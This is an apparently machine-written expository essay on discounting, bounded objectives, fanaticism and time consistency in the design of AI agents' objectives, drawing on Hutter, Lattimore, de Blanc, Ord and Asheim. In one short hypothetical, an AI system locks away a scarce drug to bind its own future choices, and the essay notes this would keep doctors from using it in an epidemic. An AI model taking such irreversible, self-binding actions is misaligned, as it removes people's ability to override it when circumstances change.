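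A very small amount of pure time preference makes the total finite. If we add a discount rate of 0.0001% a year to the uniform case with m at 1%, the sum falls from infinity to about 920 years. An evaluator who adds no time preference can't count on extinction risk to keep the total finite.

### Bounded weights, bounded welfare and a bounded total

In an objective, "bounded" can describe the weights, the welfare in each period, or the total. Bounded weights never exceed some fixed number, but they don't guarantee a finite total, since even an undiscounted sum has them, with every weight equal to 1. Bounded welfare per period guarantees a finite total only if the weights add up to a finite number. A bounded total stays between a fixed floor and ceiling whatever the outcome, and a designer can impose one without weighting by date.

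Even when the total is bounded, there may be no best choice. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can press a button once for a reward. Pressing it at step t gives 1 − 1/t, with no discounting, so the total never exceeds 1. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9, and pressing at step 11 gives slightly more. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Similarly, an AI system with this kind of objective and a medicine that improves a little each year would have no best year to release it.

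The missing property is continuity. Roughly, two futures that are the same for long enough must have nearly the same value, whatever happens afterwards. The button example violates this, because "wait a thousand steps and then press" is worth almost 1 and "wait forever" is worth 0, though they are the same for a thousand steps. Summable weights on bounded rewards guarantee continuity, because they give the distant future little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gains nothing by waiting beyond step 10. Leike notes that if the agent also has finitely many actions and possible observations at each step, an optimal policy always exists.

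### An objective with a ceiling

To see how a ceiling on the total works, let S be the total welfare of everyone, measured so that one good life counts as 1, and let the objective be

V = 1 − e^(−S/K)

with K set at ten billion. An empty world has a value of 0. Ten billion good lives give 0.63, twenty billion give 0.86, and a hundred billion give 0.99995. The value never passes 1.

V rises whenever S rises, so it ranks any two certain outcomes with finite totals the same way the plain sum does. It also doesn't depend on when people live. But each additional life adds less to V than the one before. If ten billion other people exist, one more good life adds 37% as much as it would in an empty world. If a hundred billion exist, it adds about 1/22,000 as much.

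The formula has no lower bound. If S is minus a hundred billion, V is about −22,000, so a tiny chance of an enormous amount of suffering could still dominate every decision. A designer can add a lower bound by using the mirror image of the curve for negative totals. Then, in a world that already contains a hundred billion miserable lives, preventing one more would barely change V. Many people would accept that the ten-trillionth happy life matters less than the first, but it is much harder to believe this about torture.

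In an infinite world the ceiling fails in a different way. If S is positive infinity, V is 1, so the streams (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 2, 2, …) tie at the ceiling, as they did under the plain sum. If the good and bad lives have no well-defined sum, S is undefined, and so is V.

The ceiling helps an agent that is unsure whether the world is infinite, as long as every infinite world it considers is positively infinite. Suppose it gives 99% probability to such a world and 1% to a finite one, and its actions don't change these probabilities. The infinite case then adds 0.99 to the value of every option, so the agent can still choose between them, but only by comparing their effects in the finite case, which it considers much less likely.

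### Tiny chances of vast gains

The best argument for a bounded objective is about risk. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it first lands tails. Suppose the gamble saves 2ⁿ lives if this takes n tosses. It then has a one-in-two chance of saving two people, a one-in-four chance of saving four, a one-in-eight chance of saving eight, and so on. Each of these infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to the expected number of lives saved, so the expected number is infinite.

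An agent that maximised the expected number of lives saved would therefore let eight billion people die for one play of this gamble. The gamble would save only two people half of the time, and its chance of saving more than eight billion would be about one in four billion. Every possible prize is finite. Ord adds that ordinary expected values don't distinguish the gamble from a version with all its prizes doubled, or from a 50% chance of playing it.

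Under the formula for V, the gamble is worth about as much as saving 33 lives for certain. Prizes far above ten billion lives add almost nothing, so the sum barely grows after about 33 tosses.

A simpler case involves only one prize. Someone tells an AI system that it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁰ lives if it first abandons a million people. The expected gain is a hundred million lives, so an agent with an unbounded objective accepts. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Under V, a one-in-a-trillion chance of any prize is worth at most about a hundredth of a life. Even with this ceiling, the agent gives some weight to small probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of saving far more than ten billion people is still worth about 10,000 lives, and a larger K would make it worth more.

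De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves a result about agents that, like AIXI, give some probability to every environment a computer program could produce. If the value a program can achieve under the agent's objective has no upper bound, the expected value of any course of action is either infinite or undefined. If there is no lower bound either, the expected value is always undefined.

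The proof works because a short program can describe an extremely large number. The agent gives less probability to environments with longer descriptions, but the proof assumes that these probabilities fall no faster than some computable function. De Blanc constructs a series of environments whose values grow faster than any computable function. Infinitely many of them each contribute at least 1 to the expected value, so it cannot be finite. No amount of evidence makes it finite, because there are always environments that match everything the agent has seen and contain an enormous reward later.

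De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, had reached a similar conclusion in a simpler setting, where the expected values of a computable objective converge if and only if the objective is bounded. The 2009 paper mentions other ways to make expected values converge, such as excluding some computable environments or using an uncomputable objective, but suggests that a bound may be the simplest.

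The theorem assumes that the agent's objective depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc admits may be the most questionable assumption. It therefore doesn't strictly cover an objective about welfare, which depends on what happens to other people whether or not the agent sees it. But the same difficulty can arise for any agent for which the possible stakes grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Tarsney and Wilkinson suspect that options of this kind, whose effects are always finite but have no upper limit, may challenge concern for the far future more than infinite worlds do.

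If the discount weights have a finite sum and welfare per period is capped, the total is also bounded, so this form of discounting gets the same protection. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the total cannot exceed about 100 times the cap.

### What a bound changes in finite cases

Ord objects that a bound adopted to deal with infinities also changes what people should do in finite cases. Someone with a bounded objective cannot hold that creating a happy life is equally valuable however many others there would be.

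The objection does not apply when other people's total welfare is known and the same under every option. In the formula for V, that total scales all the differences between options by the same factor, so it does not affect the ranking. This property is specific to the exponential curve, and the version with a floor loses it when totals can fall below zero. The objection does apply when the agent is unsure how many other people there are. Suppose it thinks a world with nobody else in it and a world with a hundred billion other happy people are equally likely. One policy would add a million happy lives if the first world is real, and another would add ten billion if the second is real. Under the plain sum, the second policy is worth 10,000 times as much as the first. An agent maximising V chooses the first, which it values more than three times as highly as the second.

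A bounded objective also makes the agent very cautious once things are going well. It would rather have a hundred billion good lives for certain than a 99.99% chance of a trillion and a 0.01% chance of none. Some people will find that sensible, and it may be reassuring in a powerful AI system. But the caution should not be a side effect of a bound chosen to keep the total finite, since a designer who wants it can argue for it directly.

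Ord thinks it would be rash to change our values in finite cases before mathematicians have explored other ways of handling infinite ones, such as totals that are infinite numbers of different sizes. He concedes that his own proposal remains fanatical. His best guess is that the solution lies in how much morality can demand. It might be better to take the tiny chance of a vast gain, but permissible not to. That distinction is easier to apply to a person than to a program built to choose whatever scores highest. Bostrom is less willing to treat the problem as one for decision theory alone. He argues that if decision theory works only for values with finite limits, that may count against ethical theories that insist value has no limit.

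### Discounting as the least bad option

Almost no philosophers defend discounting as a solution to these problems. An exception is Sam Enright's undergraduate dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, *Infinite Ethics and the Social Discount Rate* (2025), which Enright posted on a personal website. Enright argues that anyone who wants to add up value in an infinite world must give some locations less weight than others, and that nobody has yet proposed anything better. Enright takes no position on whether the weights should depend on time, distance or something else.

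Enright's main argument responds to the usual objection to discounting, that a person's place in a sequence can't affect how much they matter. Enright argues that in the infinite case, all the current theories make the value of a world depend on the order in which one adds up its parts. If so, the objection loses much of its force.

This reply is insufficient because a theory can allow rearranging infinitely many people to make a difference and still require that swapping two of them makes none. Discounting does not meet this weaker requirement, since giving a good life to an earlier person and a bad one to a later person scores higher than the reverse.

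Enright has a better answer to Bostrom's worry about an ethics-free zone, arguing that an agent in an infinite world without one would need infinite concern, and that it is unclear any agent could have this. The dissertation has the more modest aim of making comparisons possible at all. But an agent whose objective caps welfare per period doesn't need such a zone, since positive weights on every date can still have a finite sum. In practice, the difference between these weights and zero may be small, because at a discount rate of 1% a year, welfare 10,000 years from now has a weight of about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

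Enright admits in the dissertation that the positive arguments for discounting are weak, and doubts that discounting is part of the true moral theory. In *My Dissertation*, a blog post about the work, Enright asks "Do I really believe this?" and jokes in reply that much of philosophy consists of staking out positions that nobody has bothered to defend. The conclusion is best read as a challenge to the alternatives, so its strength depends on how weak they are.

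Its most practical suggestion is to discount so little that the discounting affects no real decision. At 0.0001% a year, the weights sum to about a million, and half of that lies within the next 693,000 years. The present generation would have almost no advantage over people born in the next few thousand years. But at a rate this low, the total would be infinite again if welfare per period could rise by even 0.0002% a year forever, so the objective would depend almost entirely on its cap to stay finite.

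## Whether an agent that discounts keeps to its plan

A finite total lets an agent pick the best plan today. But next year the agent may rank the same plans differently and drop the one it chose, even if it has learned nothing new. A time-consistent agent changes its plan only in response to new evidence.

### A plan that reverses

Suppose an AI system weights a benefit by 1/(1 + delay), where the delay is the number of years from the present. It has a scarce drug that can help 100 people in year 10, or 150 people in year 12 if it waits for a better version. Everyone helped gains the same amount.

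| When the system compares the options | 100 people in year 10 | 150 people in year 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100/11 = 9.1 | 150/13 = 11.5 |
| Year 7 | 100/4 = 25 | 150/6 = 25 |
| Year 10 | 100/1 = 100 | 150/3 = 50 |

In year 0 the system plans to wait. In year 7 it is indifferent, and in year 10 it gives the drug to the 100 people. The drug and the patients have not changed, but the extra two years lower a benefit's weight by two-thirds when judged from year 10, compared with 15% when judged from year 0.

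Under exponential discounting, a two-year delay always lowers a benefit's weight by the same percentage. At 5% a year, the reduction is about 10%, so the system prefers to help the 150 people no matter when it compares the options.

Many people make the same reversal with money. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites experiments in which people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

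### Which weights keep an agent consistent

Lattimore and Hutter let an agent have a different list of weights at each age. They call the lists consistent if, in every possible environment, the same actions are best under a later list as under the original one. They prove that this holds exactly when each later list, over the dates that remain, is the original list multiplied by a constant.

Such lists are consistent because doubling every weight doubles the value of every plan, which leaves the ranking the same.

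No other lists are consistent, because an agent will reverse some plans if the ratio between two dates' weights changes as it ages. In the drug example, year 10 has 1.18 times the weight of year 12 when the system plans in year 0, but 3 times the weight when it acts in year 10. The system therefore reverses its plan whenever the later benefit is between 1.18 and 3 times as large as the earlier one, and here it is 1.5 times as large. A similar choice can be constructed for any two dates whose ratio changes. A consistent agent must therefore keep all these ratios fixed, which means that its weights can change only by a common factor.

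Now suppose the same discount function restarts at every moment, as in the drug example. Let w(n) be the weight of a benefit n years away. A year later that benefit is n − 1 years away, so its weight has changed from w(n) to w(n − 1). For the agent to be consistent, this change must multiply every weight by the same number. Each weight is then a fixed fraction of the one before, which is exponential discounting. The economist Robert Strotz first proved this in the 1950s.

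An inconsistent agent can end up with no reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that gives equal weight to the next two steps and none to anything later. It can stop now for a reward of 1/2, at the next step for 2/3, at the one after that for 3/4, and so on. At each step it prefers to stop at the next one, so it never stops and gets nothing. Its weights always add up to 2 and it always has a best plan, so a finite total weight doesn't prevent this failure. Game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of weights, though Lattimore and Hutter note that serious problems seem rare because most games don't offer rewards like these.

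Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in an exponential discount function, do little harm. Measured by the agent's original weights, its loss is at most roughly the total difference between the lists of discount weights it uses at successive ages.

### Weights fixed to calendar dates

Designers can also avoid reversals by giving each calendar date a fixed weight that the agent uses whenever it plans. Leike discounts this way and points out that it is time consistent. This works with any list of weights. If the system in the drug example always counted from year 0, years 10 and 12 would keep their weights of 1/11 and 1/13, and the system would wait as planned.

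Those hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, but weights of t^(−β) have a finite one if β is above 1. Their effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Leike's table gives the time that contains all but a share ε of the remaining weight as about

(ε^(1/(1−β)) − 1) × t

With β = 2, 90% of the remaining weight lies in a period that starts now and lasts nine times the agent's current age, which is 90 years at age 10 and 900 years at age 100.

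*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) recommends weights of about 1/t², partly because they don't require the designer to choose a time scale. With exponential discounting, any discount factor is too short-sighted for some task. Under the 1/t² weights, the agent's planning horizon grows with its age. Hutter adds that people's horizons seem to do the same, since someone aged k rarely plans more than about k years ahead.

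This is a good reason for an agent that must learn an unfamiliar task, but a poor one for weighting people's welfare. With weights of 1/t², people in year 2 count a quarter as much as people in year 1, while people in year 1,001 count 99.8% as much as people in year 1,000. The only difference between the two cases is how long ago someone switched on the machine. Designers could soften the effect by numbering the first year 1,000 instead of 1, so that people 200 years later count 69% as much as people in the first year, but they would then be choosing a time scale.

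### Discounted reward and average reward

An agent could instead maximise its long-run average reward per step, which needs no weights. Hutter compares this average, as the number of steps grows, with the discounted value of future rewards, as the agent looks ahead from later and later dates. The discounted value is divided by the sum of the remaining weights to give a weighted average. Hutter proves that if both averages have limits, the limits are equal, for any bounded rewards and any summable weights that never increase.

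However, one limit can exist without the other. Suppose a good year is worth 1 and a bad year 0, and one good year is followed by two bad years, three good years, four bad years, and so on. The long-run average is 1/2. But the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon of an agent that discounts exponentially. The agent values the future at almost 1 at the start of a long good run and almost 0 at the start of a long bad run, so its valuations never settle. If it instead uses weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), its horizon grows with age and covers more and more runs, so its valuations settle at 1/2.

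Hutter shows that if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted limit exists whenever the average does, and that the converse holds if the horizon grows at most in proportion to age. Power weights meet both conditions, which is another reason Hutter favours them.

The long-run average is a bad objective for welfare, because no finite stretch of time affects it. An agent that maximised it would have no reason to prevent a thousand-year famine that left the average unchanged. A discounting agent would still care about the famine. Hutter's theorem doesn't remove this difference, since it concerns only how the two objectives value the very distant future.

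### Experiments with learning agents

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues tested several discount functions in AIXIjs, a browser-based simulator. The agent had an exact model of its environment. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or continue along a six-step path with a reward of 1,000 at the end. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792, while always following the path earned 33,000.

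Exponential agents with a discount factor of 0.4 or less took the small rewards, those with 0.6 or more followed the path, and none broke a plan. One hyperbolic agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set out on the path, but it never set out. An agent with weights of t^(−1.01) took the small rewards for about 100 steps, then gradually switched to the path, and earned 15,412.

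The procrastinating agent illustrates the theory well, but the other details are less reliable. At the first step, weights of t^(−1.01) make the large reward worth about 164 and six small rewards worth about 10 in total. An agent that planned perfectly would therefore have followed the path to the large reward from the start, so the early impatience probably came from the approximate search the agent used to plan. The hyperbolic agents also became more patient when their weights fell more steeply, the opposite of what the formula implies.

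Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) ran a larger test in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, training agents with hyperbolic weights on 50 Atari video games. One version fixed its weights at the start of each game, and the other restarted them at every step, as in the earlier work by Fedus and colleagues. The fixed version did better in 39 of the 50 games, with a median improvement of 18%. It also beat a restarting agent that could see how much time had passed, so the gain did not come only from knowing the time. These games end, but for tasks that may never end, Moghimi and colleagues use weights that start hyperbolic and later become exponential, which keeps the total finite.

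Theorists have also begun to extend guarantees about learning beyond exponential discounting. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) design an agent that predicts its future rewards directly, without building a model of the world. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it eventually does almost as well as possible in any environment in a very general class. An appendix extends the proof to other consistent weights, but only if they shrink at least as fast as some exponential function. This excludes t^(−β), because the horizon of those weights grows without limit and the agent looks only a limited distance ahead.

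The restriction reflects a difficulty in learning. Leike shows that an agent with a growing horizon needs stronger predictions than an agent with a limited horizon to learn to value its policy correctly. Its predictions may have to become accurate about the whole remaining future. Giving later people more weight therefore also makes it harder for the agent to learn how to benefit them.

### A training device or a moral weight

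Engineers choose most discount factors in reinforcement learning to help training, not to reflect a view about whose welfare matters. Moghimi and colleagues explain that distant rewards are hard to estimate, so giving them less weight reduces errors and makes learning more stable. With a factor very close to 1, training can become slow and erratic. An engineer may train a game-playing agent with a factor of 0.99 and then judge it by its final score, in which late points count as much as early ones.

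One way to tell whether designers use the discount factor as a training device or a moral weight is to ask whether they would raise it towards 1 if they had a much better learning algorithm. They would if it were a training device, but not if they think that later benefits are worth less.

A discount factor affects the agent's behaviour in the same way whatever the designers' reasons for choosing it. Suppose a system makes one decision a day and its reward is the welfare of hospital patients. With a factor of 0.99 per day, a benefit a year away counts only 2.6% as much as a benefit today. The system would learn to neglect next year's patients, although nobody had decided that they matter less. Designers can avoid this by rewarding each action for its predicted effect on patients' whole lives, so that long-term benefits count immediately. The quality of the forecasts then matters more than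 the discount factor.

### Agents that foresee their own reversals

An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan around this. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps, to which the agent initially gives weights of 2, 1 and 2. It can take a reward of 4 now, which is worth 8. Or it can take 1 now and choose again at the second step between two options:

- a reward of 3 at once, which makes the total worth 2 + 3 = 5 by the initial weights
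- a reward of 1 followed by 3, which makes the total worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9

The agent would like the 9. But at the second step its weights for the last two steps will be 3 and 1, so it will value the first option at 9 and the second at 6, and choose the first. If it foresees this, it takes the 4 now and gets 8 instead of 5.

In effect, the agent plays a game against its future selves. It looks for an equilibrium, a policy that none of them would want to abandon if the others kept to it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions, but there may be more than one. The agent that counts only two steps has two. In one it stops immediately and gets 1/2, and in the other it waits one step and gets 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of a unique equilibrium as another reason to use consistent weights.

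Time inconsistency also complicates training. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) explains that the standard method of improving a policy step by step generally fails for inconsistent agents, because they have no single value to improve. The paper gives conditions under which a modified method reaches an equilibrium. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) accordingly scores its hyperbolic spending and investment agents by how closely they match the equilibrium.

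The agent could also remove its own ability to change the plan later. In year 0, the system in the drug example could lock the drug away until year 12. This would protect its plan but also stop doctors from using the drug if an epidemic broke out in year 11.

### Why stationarity favours the present

Time consistency compares an agent's evaluations at different dates, while stationarity, one of the conditions in Koopmans's argument for exponential weights, concerns evaluations made at a single date. Stationarity means that adding the same first entry to the front of two streams, or removing a first entry they share, does not change their ranking. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020), in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, prove that stationarity conflicts with two kinds of fairness, even for objectives that are not weighted sums.

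The first is equal treatment in the sense of Finite Anonymity. The proof uses two mild conditions besides stationarity. If everyone has the same welfare, making the first generation worse off must make the stream worse. And the value of equal streams must not jump at levels packed densely along the whole scale. (They also assume that raising welfare never lowers a stream's value.) The second condition guarantees that we can find levels a and b, with a below b, and a level c from a up to but not including b, such that

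(a, b, b, b, …) is exactly as good as (c, c, c, c, …)

The contradiction takes four steps.

1. By stationarity, we can put c in front of both streams, so (c, a, b, b, …) is as good as (c, c, c, c, …).
2. By Finite Anonymity, we can swap the first two entries, so (a, c, b, b, …) is also as good as (c, c, c, c, …), and therefore as good as (a, b, b, b, …).
3. By stationarity, we can remove the a from the front of both, so (c, b, b, …) is as good as (b, b, b, …).
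4. But c is below b, so the first generation is worse off in (c, b, b, …), and that stream must be worse.

An objective that meets these mild conditions must therefore give up stationarity or equal treatment.

The second kind of fairness comes from the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, who objected to what she called a dictatorship of the present. This means that whenever one stream of welfare is better than another, there is some date after which no change in welfare can reverse the ranking. Suppose welfare runs from 0, the worst possible level, to 1, the best, and the discount rate is 1% a year. Then 240 years at 0.6 followed by 0 forever ranks above 240 years at 0.5 followed by 1 forever.

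Asheim and colleagues prove that every stationary objective that also satisfies Strong Pareto and continuity has this feature, at least for streams that settle towards some level. Continuity means that small changes in everyone's welfare cannot make the value jump. The best possible future has a value of 1, and each year at 0.5 added in front of it lowers that value. Because stationarity makes each step work in the same way, the value falls towards 0.5, the value of a stream that stays at 0.5 forever. Similarly, adding years at 0.6 in front of the worst possible future raises its value towards 0.6. After enough added years, the second stream is therefore worth more than the first.

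The timing of this matters a good deal. At a discount rate of 0.0001% a year, it would take 2.4 million years instead of 240. Both rates count as dictatorships under the theorem, but a designer could reasonably accept the lower one and reject the higher one.

The dictatorship remains even without stationarity. If welfare per period is bounded, any summable weights leave too little weight on the distant future for it to reverse a ranking. Under Hutter's weights of 1/(t(t + 1)), the 0.6 stream wins after 11 years when the system plans in year 1, and after just over 10,000 years when it plans in year 1,000. An agent whose planning horizon grows with age can therefore have a very short one at the start.

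Asheim and colleagues also describe a stationary rule that avoids the dictatorship by discounting the future only when the future is better than the present. If later generations will be worse off, making the present generation even richer does not count as an improvement. The rule therefore violates Strong Pareto, though it would appeal to people who worry mainly about leaving a ruined world behind. Dropping continuity also removes the conflict, but Asheim and colleagues have not found an attractive rule without it.

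### The Chichilnisky criterion

Chichilnisky's own solution adds a term for the very long run. Asheim and colleagues write it, for streams that settle towards some level, as

V = (1 − θ) × (discounted average of welfare) + θ × (level that welfare approaches)

Here θ is between 0 and 1. With θ = 1/4, a quarter of the value depends on where welfare ends up, however long it takes to get there. In the earlier example, the stream that starts at 0.5 and ends at the best possible level now ranks higher, however many years it takes to reach that level. The criterion still satisfies Strong Pareto, because the discounted average responds to every change.

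Adding a long-run term to a discounted average does not make the objective treat people equally, because the discounted average still favours earlier generations. The long-run term doesn't correct this, since changing the welfare of finitely many people doesn't affect the level that welfare approaches. The term therefore gives weight to the endless future as a whole but not to any one person in it.

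The criterion also violates stationarity. Asheim and colleagues give an example with θ = 1/4 and weights that halve each year:

x = (a, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …)
y = (a, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …)

In the first year, y is better by 1/16, so the agent plans to accept two terrible years to get a good future that never ends. A year later, the first entry is in the past, and if the agent applies the same formula to the remaining entries, x is better by 1/8 and it abandons the plan. The two terrible years are now closer, so they count for more in the discounted average, while the weight on the long run is still a quarter.

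For an agent that keeps restarting the formula, there may be no best plan. In a model of economic growth, Asheim and colleagues find that each generation gains by leaving the saving for the distant future to a later one, although the outcome is worse if no generation ever does it. If each generation considers only the capital it has inherited, there is an equilibrium in which all of them behave as if the long-run term did not exist. Better outcomes are possible if they also consider what earlier generations did. For example, each generation could preserve a certain stock of capital as long as all earlier ones had done so.

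### Whether giving up stationarity means breaking plans

An agent without a stationary objective can still keep to its plans if the way it evaluates the future can depend on the date. Asheim and colleagues describe this using a third property, time invariance, which means that the agent applies the same rule at every date, counting from that date. Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third, so an agent with a non-stationary objective must give up either time invariance or time consistency.

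Asheim and colleagues do not think non-stationary objectives are irrational. In their view, a planner can keep time invariance as long as it foresees its own reversals and chooses the best plan it will actually follow. This may be the natural choice for a society in which each generation decides for itself. A single AI system can instead store its original weights and keep using them.

Keeping to the original evaluation is straightforward with date weights such as t^(−β), but it has an unpleasant result under the Chichilnisky criterion. With a discount rate of 1% a year and θ = 1/4, the discounted average starts with 75% of the weight and the long-run term has the rest. If the agent keeps to this evaluation, the discounted average's share falls to about 52% after 100 years and 2% after 500. By year 500, the agent would sacrifice almost anything that matters to the people then alive to improve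 the endless future, so they benefit little from the fact that the present no longer dictates.

Other objectives have a similar problem. An agent that values a stream by its worst-off generation must take past generations into account to stay consistent. If one of them was worse off than anyone will be again, the agent ranks all the remaining futures equally. An agent that follows rank-discounted utilitarianism, which weights people by how well off they are compared with others, must also take past welfare into account.

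No conflict arises if the agent compares streams by adding up the differences between them at full weight. This method is stationary and time invariant, so it is consistent, and it treats people equally. However, it cannot rank every pair of streams or give every stream a finite value.

For weights fixed to dates to keep a system to its plan, every later version must also count years from the same date. Suppose a system launched in year 1 with weights of 1/t² has to choose between helping 100 people in year 60 and 120 people in year 62. By its weights, year 60 counts 1.07 times as much as year 62, so it plans to help the 120. In year 50 the developers replace it with a new version that has the same formula but counts its own launch as year 1. For the new version, year 60 counts 1.4 times as much as year 62, so it helps the 100 instead. The plan fails even though each version is consistent,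 because the two versions count years from different dates.

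## Reordering the beneficiaries and what equal treatment requires

A system that always counts years from the same date keeps to its plans, but it still gives later people's welfare less weight. A common test of equal treatment is to reorder a stream of welfare levels and see whether its value changes. Reordering can mean either adding up the same people's welfare in a different order or giving the same welfare levels to different people. Discounting makes the order of adding irrelevant, but the total still depends on who gets which level.

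### The order of adding

Imagine a policy that changes the welfare of infinitely many people. The first person gains 1, the second loses 1/2, the third gains 1/3, the fourth loses 1/4, and so on. If we add the changes in that order, they approach a definite total:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + … = ln 2, or about 0.693

Now add the same changes with two losses after every gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

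Each person's gain or loss still appears exactly once. But 1 − 1/2 is 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 is 1/6, and 1/5 − 1/10 is 1/10, so the sum becomes

1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Every term is half the matching term in the original sum, so the total is now about 0.347. The policy has lost half its value although nothing has changed for anyone.

This can happen because the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. The total therefore depends on how quickly we add terms from each. In the 19th century, Bernhard Riemann showed that reordering the terms can make such a sum equal any number. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) calls a sum unconditionally convergent if it converges whatever the order of its terms.

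Discounted sums of bounded welfare always converge in this way, because the discount weights have a finite sum, which keeps both the total gains and the total losses finite. In the example, if the nth person lives in year n and the discount rate is 1% a year, the total is about 0.688 whatever order people are counted in.

Without weights, a total can still depend on the order of addition, even in a richer number system. Ord measures infinite totals with infinite numbers of different sizes, and notes that the St Petersburg gamble then has two possible values. Adding the contributions toss by toss gives a much larger infinite number than going through all the whole-number prizes in order of size, because most of those prizes are impossible and contribute nothing.

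### Who gets which welfare level

Suppose an AI system can give a benefit worth 10 to someone alive now or to someone who will live 100 years from now. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the later benefit counts as only about 3.7. Either way, one person gets the benefit and the other does not, but the objective ranks giving it to the person alive now much higher.

No weighted sum can treat all beneficiaries equally and still give every bounded stream of welfare a finite total, unless every weight is zero. If swapping two people's welfare never changes the sum, those two people must have equal weights. Equal treatment requires this for every pair, so all the weights must be equal, and infinitely many equal nonzero weights add up to infinity. A designer who uses a weighted sum can only make the inequality small, by choosing a very low discount rate.

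Finite Anonymity and Strong Anonymity both rule out any such inequality, however small. Strong Anonymity also covers reorderings of infinitely many people. A third condition of equal treatment in the literature, Isomorphism Invariance, requires that the ranking of two streams stay the same when we reorder both in the same way.

Isomorphism Invariance, which Goodman and Lederman call Permutation Invariance, rules out favouring particular people or positions when comparing two streams, but it doesn't require a stream to be as good as its own reordering. Discounting violates this principle too. At 1% a year, a benefit of 10 to someone today beats a benefit of 20 to someone in a century, because the 20 is discounted to 7.4. If the two people trade places in both outcomes, the 10 is discounted to 3.7 and the 20 isn't discounted, so the ranking reverses.

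Strong Anonymity implies the other two conditions. Isomorphism Invariance also implies Finite Anonymity, provided that the objective can compare any two streams that differ for only finitely many people. To see why, take two streams that differ only because two people have swapped levels. If one stream were better, swapping those people in both streams would turn each stream into the other, and the worse one would have to be better. So the streams must be equally good. (A longer reordering of finitely many people is a series of such swaps.)

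Finite Anonymity alone is a weak guarantee. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, describes a contrived rule devised by the economist Luc Lauwers, which scores a stream by the level that its even-numbered entries approach. The rule gives these two streams the same score of 1:

(0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)
(5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, …)

It ignores half of humanity but satisfies Finite Anonymity, since moving finitely many levels never changes the limit of the remaining entries. It fails Isomorphism Invariance because the scores become 0 and 5 if each odd-numbered person trades places with the next person in both streams.

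### Why Strong Anonymity conflicts with Pareto

It might seem best to require Strong Anonymity and be done with it. But Strong Anonymity contradicts Strong Pareto, as Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria*, show with an example that goes back to Luc Van Liedekerke:

(1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
(1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

The streams differ only in that person 2 has 1 in the lower stream, so the lower stream is better under Strong Pareto. But it is also a reordering of the upper stream. Person 2 takes the 1 that belonged to person 3, person 3 takes person 5's, person 5 takes person 7's, and so on through the odd numbers. Person 2's old 0 goes to person 4, whose own 0 goes to person 6, and so on. Each level in the upper stream goes to exactly one person in the lower stream, so the streams are equally good under Strong Anonymity.

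We also cannot combine the two ideas by calling a stream better if some reordering of it leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020) note in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being* that another reordering of the upper stream gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), so the stream would be both better and worse than itself.

Weak Pareto is much harder to reject, because it applies only when everyone gains. It conflicts with Strong Anonymity too. Number infinitely many people with all the integers, negative ones included, and let person n have welfare 2ⁿ/(1 + 2ⁿ). This rises with n but always stays between 0 and 1. Now move everyone up one step, so that each person gets the level that the next person had:

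| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 | … |
| After | … | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 8/9 | … |

Everyone gains, yet the collection of welfare levels is the same as before. This is possible because there is no highest or lowest level. With finitely many people, the person at the top would have no higher level to move to, and nobody would be left at the lowest level. We can still list these people as an ordinary stream, in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. The individual gains sum to 1 in any order, so an objective that adds up differences person by person ranks the change as a clear improvement, while Strong Anonymity requires the objective to rank the two outcomes as equally good.

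The example relies on a chain of welfare levels that keeps rising in one direction and keeps falling in the other. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, show that a numerical objective can satisfy both Strong Anonymity and Weak Pareto exactly when the possible levels contain no such chain. Whole numbers from 0 upwards meet this condition because they cannot keep falling forever. So does any scale with finitely many levels, such as one a computer stores to a fixed number of digits.

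When welfare levels are whole numbers, Dubey and Laguzzi's objective first compares the number of people at the lowest level, and fewer is better. If the numbers are finite and equal, it moves up to the next level. Once it reaches a level with infinitely many people, the people above that level don't affect the ranking. It therefore ranks (0, 1, 0, 1, …) and (0, 5, 0, 5, …) equally, although half the people are better off by 4 in the second. The objective is also stationary. This does not contradict the proof that stationarity conflicts with equal treatment, because that proof requires densely packed welfare levels.

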